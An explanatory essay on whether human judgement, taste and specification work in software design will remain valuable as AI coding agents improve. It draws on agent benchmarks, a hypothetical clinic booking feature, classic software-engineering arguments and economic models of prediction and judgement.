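# Human judgement and taste in software design as AI coding improves

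## What is in dispute

Software design means deciding what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. Usually the same people have designed the software and written the code, and employers have paid for both as one job. In many settings, most of the code is now written by coding agents, which are AI models that read files, write code, run commands and check results over many steps with little supervision. People still decide what to build and have to recognise a good design when an agent produces one. The dispute is about whether this remaining work is a lasting skill or the next thing to be automated.

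### From request to result

A coding agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines the harness as the software around the model that manages its tools, its prompts and the information it receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when someone types a request into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness adds the request to a longer text that holds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder. The model reads this text and produces either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists files. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times and ends when the model writes a message instead of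 requesting another tool.

That closing message often reports finished work, but Bolin notes that it can also be a question for the user. In either case, the harness then returns control to the user. The basic loop doesn't require an agent to ask questions, so whether it asks or guesses depends on the model and its instructions.

Coding agents have a lot of information available before they need to ask anyone. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent can read every file in the project, the recent history of changes, a file of project instructions, and notes it saved in earlier sessions. Even a small amount of information can be enough. The programmer Simon Willison put a single example of a screenshot command in an instruction file, and the agent worked out from it how to take screenshots of other websites. Anthropic's guide tells users "You don't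 need perfect prompts" and advises them to start with what they want and then refine it.

A good agent also checks its work before it finishes. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent adding a like button reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a result that appears to work. How it checks matters a lot. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an experiment by the company LangChain, which kept the model fixed and improved only the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from making the agent run its code instead of rereading it and deciding it looked fine. Running the code exposes crashes, but not violations of a team's unwritten rules.

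### How capable agents are in December 2026

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model's time horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve in under three months, though the 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

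METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. Fithian also found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty.

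Some projects are larger than anything in these tests. *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) describes how one developer directed a group of agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The agents produced more than a million lines of code in 11 days, at a cost of roughly $165,000 at list prices. The work was easier because the old program already showed what the new one had to do.

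Results are weaker where nobody can supply that kind of answer key. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Faisal reports, however, that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, where a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has too few such tasks to support a forecast.

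Everyday work also looks harder for agents than the tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's own finding that agents working without help finish 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff delegate to them. Agents also fail 75% of OpenAI's complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. The investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with estimates built on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees. Naam blames benchmarks that favour tasks a machine can mark. That seems right but incomplete, as these totals don't separate failures of skill from failures caused by missing instructions, and the two have very different implications for the people giving the instructions.

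### A clinic asks for online cancellation

A hypothetical case makes the missing instructions easier to see. Patients can book appointments on a medical clinic's website but must phone reception to cancel them. The practice manager asks a coding agent to add online cancellation to the site.

The manager has an *intent*, which is what the person asking wants the software to do, including wishes they haven't stated or haven't yet formed. The manager has not given a *specification*, a statement of what software must do that is precise enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. The manager's sentence is an *underspecified request* because many different programs would satisfy it, and the manager would accept only some of them. Here are eleven of the decisions it leaves open.

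| Decision | Two answers that both fit the request | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code should live | In the existing booking module, or in a new one | Existing code and documents |
| How patients prove who they are | The login they use for booking, or a link by email | Existing code and documents |
| What the site logs | The time only, or also who cancelled | Existing code and documents |
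| What happens if a patient cancels while a receptionist moves the same appointment | The second person sees a warning, or silently overwrites the first | Common convention |
| Whether the site asks patients to confirm | One click, or two | Common convention |
| How much notice patients must give | None, or 24 hours | The client alone |
| Whether patients get their deposit back | Always, or only with enough notice | The client alone |
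| Who receives a message about it | Reception, or the doctor as well | The client alone |
| Which appointments patients may cancel online | All of them, or all except check-ups after surgery | The client alone |
| Who gets the free slot | Whoever visits the site first, or the next person on a waiting list | Nobody yet |
| What happens to patients who cancel repeatedly | Nothing, or they must phone in future | Nobody yet |

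The agent can settle the first three by reading the existing code. If the system already logs a name and a time for every other change to an appointment, it should do the same for cancellations. The agent can settle the next two by following convention. Booking systems commonly guard against two people changing the same record at once, and a competent developer wouldn't ask the manager about it.

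The agent can't determine the notice period from reading and convention alone. Suppose the receptionists insist on 24 hours over the phone but waive it for parents of sick children, and have never written this down. The agent can guess 24 hours, which is sensible but wrong for those parents. Or it can seek *clarification*, which means asking the requester questions to settle what a request leaves open. The manager knows the answer or can ask the receptionists.

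The free slot is a different kind of problem because the clinic has never had a policy for filling it. Until now, a receptionist rang whichever patient came to mind, so no file contains the answer and the manager can't recall one. A question from the agent is still useful, because it makes the manager notice that there is something to decide. But the clinic then has to choose a policy, and some patients will benefit more than others.

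The source of a decision can change. If the clinic's terms and conditions mention 24 hours, an agent can look up the notice period. But if the receptionists have ignored those terms for years, an agent that relies on the terms will build the wrong thing despite having good evidence. With better records, an agent could look up the answers for several rows of the table, but not for the last two until someone at the clinic decides them.

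### Judgement, taste and execution

Deciding who gets the cancelled slot takes *judgement*, which means choosing among options, such as what to build or which risks to accept, when goals conflict or information is missing. Offering the slot to a waiting list is fairer, but opening it to anyone may fill it faster. Judgement is also needed before anyone types a request. If the clinic's main problem is patients who don't turn up, text reminders might help more than a cancel button.

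Some of these choices depend on *domain expertise*, which is knowledge of the problem the software is meant to solve rather than of programming. A nurse sees at once why a check-up after surgery shouldn't disappear with a click, but a programmer might not.

*Taste* is the ability to tell a better design from a worse one when both work and no rule decides between them. Suppose the agent produces two versions of the feature. One adds a "cancelled" status to the appointment record and a short function that sets it. The other copies the whole booking module and alters the copy. Patients can't tell them apart. Six months later the clinic wants online rescheduling, and whoever builds it on the second version must make every change twice. The first version has better *design quality*, meaning that people can more easily understand, change and extend it, separately from whether it works today. A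 person with taste would see this difference when the code arrives, before the clinic asks for rescheduling.

*Execution* is turning a settled decision into working code. Once the manager has chosen 24 hours, a developer or an agent can write the rule and an *acceptance test* in minutes. An acceptance test checks, often automatically, that the delivered software does what the client required. Here, it might try to cancel 23 hours ahead and confirm that the site blocks it.

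In *What Remains of Software Engineering* (2026), the roboticist Chris Paxton divides engineering in nearly the same way. He defines taste as determining what is good, judgement as knowing which problems are worth solving and how to formulate them, and execution as pursuing the goals once someone has formulated them.

The way developers train models is a reason to expect agents to be uneven across the three. Developers rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. As Newsroom America's report explains, this has worked in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A test can check the 24-hour rule, but the copied booking module passes all of today's tests, and the problems it causes show up half a year later.

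### Three questions that people run together

Three separate questions are in dispute: whether models can infer what people want from vague requests, whether stating intent precisely remains the core of software work, and what happens to the demand for developers. As the clinic shows, even if models are good at guessing what people want, it doesn't follow that programmers will no longer be needed.

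If an agent could handle the first nine decisions perfectly by reading, following convention and asking the practice manager a few short questions, careful prompting would be unnecessary. Someone would still have to decide who gets the free slot, but the manager, who has never written code, is better placed to do that than any developer. The clinic would still need human judgement, but it wouldn't hire anyone to provide it.

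Developers could lose out even if agents stay poor at guessing and precise specifications therefore remain essential. One person who writes good specifications might keep ten agents busy and do the work that once took a team. But demand for developers could also rise, whether or not agents guess well, if cheaper development leads thousands of clinics to order software they could never afford before. How much more software people buy as it gets cheaper depends on customers, so it can't be measured by testing models.

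Even the first two questions can have different answers. If an agent guessed everything the manager wanted, the manager would still want a way to check that it had. Clicking through the finished page may be enough for a cancel button, but a mistake in refunds can go unnoticed for months, so the clinic might want the refund rule in writing with a test attached. Precision would then still be useful for checking the work, even though it was no longer needed to request it.

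### The main positions

Paul Dix, who founded the database company InfluxData, thinks that writing code by hand and having other people review it is becoming obsolete. He expects agents to produce most software and people to review the end result without reading the code.

Paxton expects agents to take over execution completely, but to need help with judgement and struggle with taste. On this view, judgement and taste become more valuable as execution gets cheaper. As a working rule, Paxton assumes AI can solve any problem a person can describe perfectly, which leaves people to find the problems worth describing.

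*We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) predicts a larger role for agents and is more hopeful about jobs. Its forecast assumes that agents will take over the entire development cycle, including testing and maintenance, and that the world's need for software has no upper limit. The essay holds that the remaining job is finding out what people want, and that nobody can automate it.

In *We are programming minds now*, Geudens (2026) predicts that traditional programmers will be obsolete sooner than most of them expect. Geudens thinks programming will become the task of defining goals and values for an increasingly autonomous system, and that most programmers' training has not prepared them for it.

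Another view is that models will also acquire judgement, but later than coding ability because judgement is harder to train and score. OpenAI's plans are partly consistent with this view. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, it describes that researcher as working under human supervision, and it reports that people currently set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

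In *Do programmers have a future?*, the Python trainer Reuven Lerner (2026) accepts that AI is shrinking software teams and that computer science graduates can't find work, but he still expects the world to need more programmers than it has now.

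## Arguments from the nature of software

The belief that people will keep the hard part of software work is older than language models. Its best-known arguments come from the 1970s and 1980s, when new programming languages and program generators were promoted as replacements for programmers. Programmers still quote these arguments against coding agents, but only some parts still apply, because coding agents, unlike the older tools, can guess what a user means.

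### Why specification may be unavoidable

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks divides the difficulty of building software into the essential and the accidental. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself, because someone has to work out which data and rules the program needs and how they fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools used to build the software, such as awkward languages and slow machines. Brooks thought most of the big gains up to then had come from removing accidental difficulty.

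That limits what better tools can do. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, eliminating it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). Eliminating half the effort doubles output, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks doubted that it was that high. He thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it", so making it easier to say could help only a little.

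Brooks divided the work by where the difficulty comes from, which leaves open who can do it, though people sometimes take the division as proof that AI can't do the essential part. An agent that decides how a booking site should handle two people changing the same appointment is doing essential work. Brooks's ceiling holds for tools that only make ideas easier to express. He did discuss AI, but the kind he took most seriously was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists.

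Brooks's point about clients has held up better. Clients "do not know what they want", he wrote, and even with engineers to help them, they can't completely specify a modern product before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended prototypes, rough working versions that a client can react to. Agents have made these much easier to build. His point supports the view that somebody must draw the requirements out of the client, but it also undermines the idea that a complete written specification should come first.

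The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked a different hope, that programming would become easy once machines understood ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, he argued that formal notation is a help rather than a burden, because a few simple rules decide whether a formal text is legitimate and exclude most nonsense. In ordinary language, people easily talk nonsense without noticing. He also denied that changing the interface merely shifts a fixed amount of work from the person to the machine, since communicating across the interface is work too, and a looser interface can mean more of it on both sides.

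People who have never programmed now get working software by asking for it, so Dijkstra was wrong to expect machines that understand ordinary language to be about as hard to use as to build. Ordinary language can still hide nonsense, though. "Patients can cancel up to a day before" sounds clear, but it leaves open whether a patient with a Monday appointment can cancel on Sunday, when the office is shut. An earlier note by Dijkstra cites a 1963 compiler for "plain English" (a compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions) and describes how such mistakes get past a reviewer. A reviewer who understands the problem but not programming sees familiar words, recognises the problem and is probably satisfied.

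Peter Naur went further and doubted that any text could hold everything programmers know about a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he called this knowledge a theory. People who have it can explain how the program relates to the activity it serves, why each part is the way it is, and how a new demand should fit in. He regarded the theory as the main product of programming and the documents as secondary.

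Naur's main example is a compiler. A second group of programmers had to extend it to a slightly larger language, and the original group gave them the full code, long design discussions and personal advice. In several major cases the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, although the documentation covered at length the facilities they should have used. The original group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over without that advice. About ten years on, the old structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone.

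Naur's account explains well how taste fails in practice, but it's weaker as an argument about agents. He drew on experience with a few large systems and had no comparison group. He thought the theory behind a program can't be written down because it depends on seeing similarities that no one can put into rules, as with faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Computers now recognise faces without anyone having written the rules, because they learned from examples. The agents that rewrote Bun also got a long way by reading existing code, though reproducing an old program's behaviour is easier than extending the program in keeping with its design.

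Naur's theory also covers the world outside the program, and his argument is much harder to answer there, because no one, however skilled at reading code, can learn from it that a clinic's receptionists have been ignoring the clinic's written terms.

One argument is that a sufficiently detailed specification is already code. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes it in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using the example of Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification of Symphony and invites users to have an agent build the program from it in any language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code, including lists of database fields, the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and whole algorithms. The specification was one sixth as long as the program that came with it. When Gonzalez asked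 Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty project.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a text that settles everything a program does is itself a program, whatever it looks like, and takes the same precision to write. But a specification a sixth as long as the code is still much shorter than the code, and one failed build in March 2026 is weak evidence about later models. classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes a more extreme case, in which Drew Breunig published a software library as 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests, with no code, and Claude turned these into 250 lines of Python. The text was therefore a sixth as long as the code in one case and four times as long in the other. How long a specification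 needs to be depends on how much its author can leave for the reader to work out.

### What a request can leave out

Programmers have always worked from incomplete descriptions. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of adding a ready-made library to a program. Programmers rarely read the library's thousands of lines of code, and rely instead on a short introduction, a few function names and many unwritten assumptions. A coding agent also works from an incomplete description, but it has to infer what a person wants rather than what existing software does.

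The same essay unintentionally shows how much a reader can fill in when a test is incomplete. It recommends running a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checking that each item in the result is no larger than the next. A function that ignored its input and returned an empty list would pass every time. No competent programmer or current model would write that function when asked to sort a list, because sorting has a conventional meaning that makes up for the gap in the test. A clinic's refund rule may have no such conventional meaning.

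Filling every gap in a written specification takes a lot of work. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Extra text can also do harm. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* warns that when old plans, examples and design documents pile up, an agent may try to follow several conflicting versions of the truth at once. Well-organised code with clear names and useful error messages can provide much of the guidance that a specification would. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* therefore recommends a specification that covers only the next change and the decisions behind it.

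Eisele, in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, defends specifications as a way to reduce total effort. With almost no specification, work starts at once, but a person must judge every result and send back the wrong ones. With a full specification, automatic tests do most of the checking, but the specification takes a lot of effort to write. Eisele expects total effort to follow a U-shaped curve, with the lowest point around well-structured acceptance criteria, but bases this on reasoning, not measurements. If models get better at filling in missing details, fewer results will need correcting, and the lowest point should move towards shorter specifications.

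A person doesn't have to write the specification either. Eisele suggests that one agent draft it, marking assumptions and open questions, and that another check it for contradictions and gaps. The person then answers the questions and approves the text. They still need to read it carefully, because a specification can differ from what its author meant.

### The arithmetic of guessing

If a request leaves 20 choices open and the model makes each one acceptably with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are acceptable is *p*²⁰. At 95% per choice, that chance is about 36%, so the model makes at least one unacceptable choice in nearly two-thirds of such requests. At 99% per choice, it is about 82%. For a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, the model would need about 99.7% on each choice.

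If the model gets correct answers to questions about ten of the twenty choices and has a 95% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, its chance of getting all twenty right rises from 36% to 60%. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| What happens with the 20 choices | Calculation | Chance that all are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses all of them at 95% | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
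| The model guesses all of them at 99% | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |
| The model asks about ten and guesses ten at 95% | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| The model asks about ten hard ones and guesses ten easy ones at 99% | 0.99¹⁰ | 90% |
| The model asks about ten easy ones and guesses ten hard ones at 91% | 0.91¹⁰ | 39% |
| Any answer will do for ten, and the model guesses the rest at 95% | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| The choices form four groups, each entirely right or entirely wrong | 0.95⁴ | 81% |

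The fourth and fifth rows describe the same model, which has an average accuracy of 95% and asks ten questions in both cases. Its chance of success is 90% if it asks about the ten choices it is more likely to get wrong and 39% if it asks about the other ten. An agent therefore needs to identify its least reliable guesses, which is a different skill from guessing well.

Real choices usually depend on one another. A model that is wrong about what kind of business it is working for will probably get several choices wrong together. If the 20 choices form four groups of five, and each group is either all right or all wrong, the chance of a perfect result rises to 81%. If all 20 depend on a single judgement, it is 95%. The average is one wrong choice per job in all these cases, so when choices depend on one another, fewer jobs contain errors but those jobs contain more of them.

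Dependence can also lower the odds. Two answers may each be acceptable alone but not together, such as letting customers cancel at the last minute and always returning their deposit. Eisele points out that when one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent builds on the first one's misreading without any sign that something is wrong.

The 95% already allows for questions with several acceptable answers. Suppose the model picks the client's favourite answer 80% of the time, and the client would accept three quarters of its other picks. Its guesses are then acceptable 95% of the time. It would match the client's favourite on all 20 choices in only about 1% of jobs, but it would satisfy the client in 36%. If the client would accept any sensible answer on ten of the choices, that rises to 60%, the same as if the model had asked the client about ten.

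What software a client will accept depends partly on price. Brooks recounts that a company buying a $2 million computer in 1960 felt it could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program made to fit its own procedures. Buyers of $50,000 office machines in the 1980s couldn't afford such a program, so they changed their procedures to fit a standard package. Agents make custom software affordable again, so clients may become fussier, which would leave the model with fewer acceptable answers.

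A project can also recover from wrong guesses. If the client's review catches four out of five of them and the agent fixes those, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% per choice, and the chance that every choice is right rises from 36% to 82%. The arithmetic therefore supports checking results as much as writing better requests.

### Su's case against taste

Recognising a good design is different from checking whether software meets the client's wishes. Many people in the industry now expect taste to keep them employed. Su (2026) disagrees in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, and the first objection is to how people use the word.

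Su argues that some people who say AI lacks taste use the word to mean whatever current AI can't do. When models could write code, taste meant knowing the best interface, and when they could design interfaces, it meant knowing which apps people want. Others use the word for a quality that only humans could have. Either definition makes the claim that AI lacks taste true by construction, so no result could count against it. Su compares this to the way people kept redefining artificial general intelligence each time a computer mastered another game or art.

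This is a fair criticism of many loose claims about taste, but anyone making such a claim can easily avoid it by defining taste before looking at what models can do. Researchers can then run a test that could favor either side, in which people and models judge the same pairs of working designs and the researchers later check which designs were easier to change.

Su's other argument is that taste is real and important, but almost nobody has the taste of Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder. Someone who did would become more powerful as AI shortens the path from an idea to a product. Su has worked with many product managers who thought they were like Jobs and reports that none of them were, including the talented ones. Su also thinks most people's sense of what the public will love is probably no better than AI's.

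Su doesn't compare people with models, so that last step is a guess. Producing hits is also a strange standard for most software, because very few programs need to be hits, and whether one becomes a hit depends on timing and marketing as well as design. A practice manager has to recognise what suits one clinic, which takes knowledge of the clinic more than rare talent. Su's argument about careers is stronger. A skill can become more valuable while most people who claim to have it gain nothing, and a typical developer has to compete with the model that clients can actually use, rather than with a caricature of it.

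### Decide, execute, deliver

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about software engineers, and their argument doesn't depend on taste. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". In Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, deciding covers framing the problem, specifying requirements and setting priorities; executing covers designing and implementing code; and delivering covers testing, integration, deployment and maintenance. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't be enough to automate the outer two.

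Their evidence includes a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, who spent about 15% of a typical day writing or reading code and another 15% in meetings. If AI eliminated the 15% spent on code and nothing else changed, each developer would produce about 18% more, according to Brooks's formula. But the developers also spent 14% of the day debugging, 8% running tests and 2% on documentation, and agents now do some of all three. Eliminating all four activities, which take up 39% of the day, would raise output by about 64%. Meeting time might fall too, because some meetings exist to coordinate people whom a smaller team wouldn't need.

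Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a working paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, on developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to Wladawsky-Berger, one type of coding agent increased the number of lines these developers wrote by 741%, but releases of finished software rose by only 20%. This is good evidence that something other than writing code currently holds projects back, but it doesn't show whether the same obstacle would remain with a better model.

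The argument about delivery is weaker than it first appears. It rests partly on today's AI being too unreliable for organisations to ship critical software without fully understanding and testing it, and better models might fix that. *We are all Product Engineers now* accepts that agents are still poor at reviewing, testing and running software, but finds no structural reason why they couldn't learn. That view seems more likely to be right for testing and deployment, because computers can check much of this work.

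Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic, but their sandwich model puts design in the middle layer with coding. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that a developer whose strength is recognising clean code will stay in demand.

Their case is strongest for deciding. In *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, Mastykarz (2026) lists eight questions that a large organisation must answer before anyone can add a button, and observes that very few are about writing code. Most require knowledge of the organisation. Even so, a well-run company could write down which service owns the feature, which security rules apply and which other systems it affects, and an agent could look up the answers. "Why wasn't this implemented before?" is harder, because the answer may exist only in someone's memory. The company may also never have agreed which business constraints to optimise for.

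### Obstacles that better models would not remove

Agents make some mistakes simply because they lack skill, such as missing a standard safeguard, failing to notice that a request is ambiguous, asking about the wrong things or patching a design in the wrong place. Nothing in Brooks, Dijkstra or Naur shows that these failures are permanent.

Private information is a different kind of obstacle, because even a very capable agent can't know a fact that only a receptionist knows until somebody tells it. A more capable agent will ask a better question, though, and the receptionist can answer it in ten seconds.

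Preferences that haven't formed yet are harder still, because the client has nothing to report. A model might predict what the client would settle on after trying a few prototypes and build that first, and sometimes this will work well. But if the client would come to like whichever version they saw first, there is no single answer to predict, and the model's choice of what to show affects which version they prefer. A client who cares about the result would want to know about that influence.

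When the people involved disagree, knowing exactly what each of them wants doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose receptionists want fewer phone calls, doctors want full days, and some patients can't use a website. An agent can work out how each policy would burden each group, and may well suggest a compromise nobody had thought of, but somebody with authority still has to choose who bears the burden. An organisation could give that authority to an AI system, but that would be a decision about power, which wouldn't follow automatically from higher test scores.

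Customers, courts and regulators want someone to be accountable for harm, and a better model doesn't change who is liable. It might change what the accountable person has to do. Organisations already run packages whose code they have never read, relying on the supplier's record and contract. If agents built up a comparable record, a manager could sign off software based on tests and guarantees. Wladawsky-Berger quotes a warning from the software researchers Mary Shaw, Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks that programmers who can't evaluate code risk becoming like the sorcerer's apprentice, able to start the magic but not to control it. That warning is right as long as human evaluation catches errors that other checks miss.

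So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some obstacles don't depend on how capable AI is, but the people best placed to deal with them often aren't software engineers, as with the clinic's free slot.

### Earlier predictions of the end of programming

Brooks wrote in 1986 that people had been anticipating "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, for almost 40 years. The phrase first referred to assemblers, which turned short codes into machine instructions, and later to compilers for languages such as Fortran. Brooks quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. On this view, each new tool let people write less, but they were still programming.

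COBOL, a business language from 1959, used English-like words so that managers could read the programs, but writing it still became a profession. The "fourth-generation" languages of the 1970s and 1980s let users state what they wanted in a report without specifying the steps to produce it. Program generators were supposed to do even more. In a press release for USE.IT, Higher Order Software said that developers would create a specification on a graphics terminal, and that the system would find logical errors in the specification and then generate the code and documentation automatically. Somebody still had to create the specification, and checking it for logical errors can't reveal a rule that is consistent but wrong.

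Brooks noticed that generators did work in a few areas, such as sorting and solving some differential equations. These problems can be described by a few parameters, and they have many known solution methods and explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software. Coding agents now generate ordinary software from loose descriptions, so the sceptics have sometimes been wrong too.

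Both sides tend to overlook the success of spreadsheets. Brooks reported that by 1986 people routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for many tasks that would once have needed custom COBOL programs. Many of these users couldn't write a program. Someone still had to decide what to calculate, but an accountant could now do it without a programmer. Spreadsheets are a closer precedent than COBOL for a practice manager with a coding agent.

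Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who builds such tools, makes a current version of Parnas's remark. *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (Brooker, 2026) describes a method in which developers maintain specifications and agents produce the code. Brooker denies that this means finishing the design in advance. He thinks it moves design to a higher level, as a higher-level language does.

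Forecasters made the opposite mistake with prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests so that a language model responds well. Su recalls that in about 2024 journalists presented it as the lasting profession that would follow software development. Models then became good enough to produce useful code without skilful prompts, and people stopped talking about prompt engineering. Su expects the same to happen to taste within two years. That forecast extends one trend to another case, which is the habit Su's essay criticises. Prompt engineering also hasn't vanished completely. Eisele gives readers carefully worded prompts for drafting specifications and warns that simply asking an agent to write requirements produces "polished fog".

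The older cases show that users still have to make the decisions when notation gets easier, but they are weak evidence about coding agents. The present dispute is about how far agents can fill gaps with sensible guesses and ask what the user meant, and an assembler or a COBOL compiler could do neither. Prompt engineering is a closer comparison because it involves language models, but it is only one case. Much of the skill consisted of working around a model's defects, so it lost value as the defects went away. Some of what developers call taste may lose value in the same way, if it consists mainly of spotting mistakes that models will stop making. Knowing which patients a clinic should put first wouldn't lose value for that reason, because it isn't knowledge about the model.

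## What economic theory predicts for judgement and for developers

In economics, a skill is a *complement* to AI if it becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper, and a *substitute* if it becomes less valuable. Execution is mostly a substitute, since a client who can get working code from a coding agent has less reason to pay a person to write it. Judgement looks like a complement, because cheaper code means more projects and every project needs decisions. Several economic models support this view, but they depend on assumptions about what AI can't do. Rising demand for judgement also doesn't guarantee developers jobs or good pay.

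### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats AI as a cheap source of prediction, where prediction means using known information to produce missing information. The paper uses "judgement" more narrowly than most programmers do, to mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A bank's software can predict whether a card payment is fraudulent, but someone still has to work out how much refusing an honest customer costs the bank, compared with letting a thief through.

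Their basic model has two possible situations and two actions. The safe action is always worth *S*. The risky action is worth *R* if it suits the situation and *r* if it doesn't, where *R* > *S* > *r*. Prediction reveals which situation has arisen, and judgement reveals what the risky action would be worth in it. Before any judgement, the risky action has a probability *v* of suiting each situation.

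Suppose the clinic must decide whether to refund the deposit when a patient cancels late. Refunding it is always worth 10. Keeping it is worth 14 if patients accept the rule and 2 if they leave in anger. Half of these patients were ill and half forgot. The manager hasn't thought this through and, for each group separately, considers 14 and 2 equally likely.

| What the clinic has | What it does | Formula | Average value |
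|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Refunds everyone, because keeping deposits is worth only 8 on average | *S* | 10 |
| Prediction only | Knows who was ill, but still can't tell whether keeping the deposit is wise, so refunds everyone | *S* | 10 |
| Judgement only | Keeps deposits only if that suits both groups, which has a probability of one quarter | *v*²*R* + (1 − *v*²)*S* | 11 |
| Both | Keeps deposits from any group where that is wise | *vR* + (1 − *v*)*S* | 12 |

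Prediction and judgement are complements here in the sense that prediction has no value without judgement and raises the value of judgement from 1 to 2.

The table leaves out the time that judgement takes. If judgement is too slow, managers won't use it. If it is very quick, a manager without predictions will think through both groups, while one with predictions only has to think through the group that has turned up. Making judgement even quicker therefore helps the manager without predictions more. Agrawal and colleagues prove that once judgement is fast enough, better prediction lowers the return to improving judgement, so the two become substitutes.

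A bigger limitation is that the authors assume only people can judge. They wrote in 2019 that an AI had no way to "impute a utility function that resides with humans" beyond simple experiments in closed settings. The model therefore shows what follows if judgement stays human, but it can't be evidence that judgement will.

Even on that assumption, people don't keep every decision. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a machine can handle frequent situations once somebody has worked out the best response and written it down. It can also apply a default in situations nobody can predict. That leaves people with situations that are predictable but too uncommon for anyone to have written a rule. At the clinic, somebody will soon write a rule for forgotten appointments, but a person may need to decide what to do about a parent who has cancelled three times because of a sick child.

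In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same three economists describe how the middle group could shrink. Each time a person overrules a machine, the machine gains an example to learn from. They name limits to this, including rare events, privacy, and workers who have a reason to sabotage the training of their replacement. Developers who reject an agent's designs all day could supply many examples about code structure, while a clinic that chooses a policy for free slots once in ten years supplies very few.

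### Finding the next improvement

Coding agents do much more than predict, so a later model fits them better. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) consider a worker who improves a product step by step. At each step, the worker spots another worthwhile improvement with probability γ, which the authors call opportunity judgement. Making the improvement brings a net benefit *M*\*, and the process stops when the worker can't find another one. The expected value of the whole process is

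*V* = γ*M*\* / (1 − γ).

A worker with γ = 0.5 produces value *M*\*, and a worker with γ = 0.9 produces nine times that. Suppose a coding agent makes improvements easier to make and doubles *M*\* from 1 to 2. The value the first worker produces rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 9 to 18, so the gap grows from 8 to 16. In this model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgement more valuable but replaces implementation skill.

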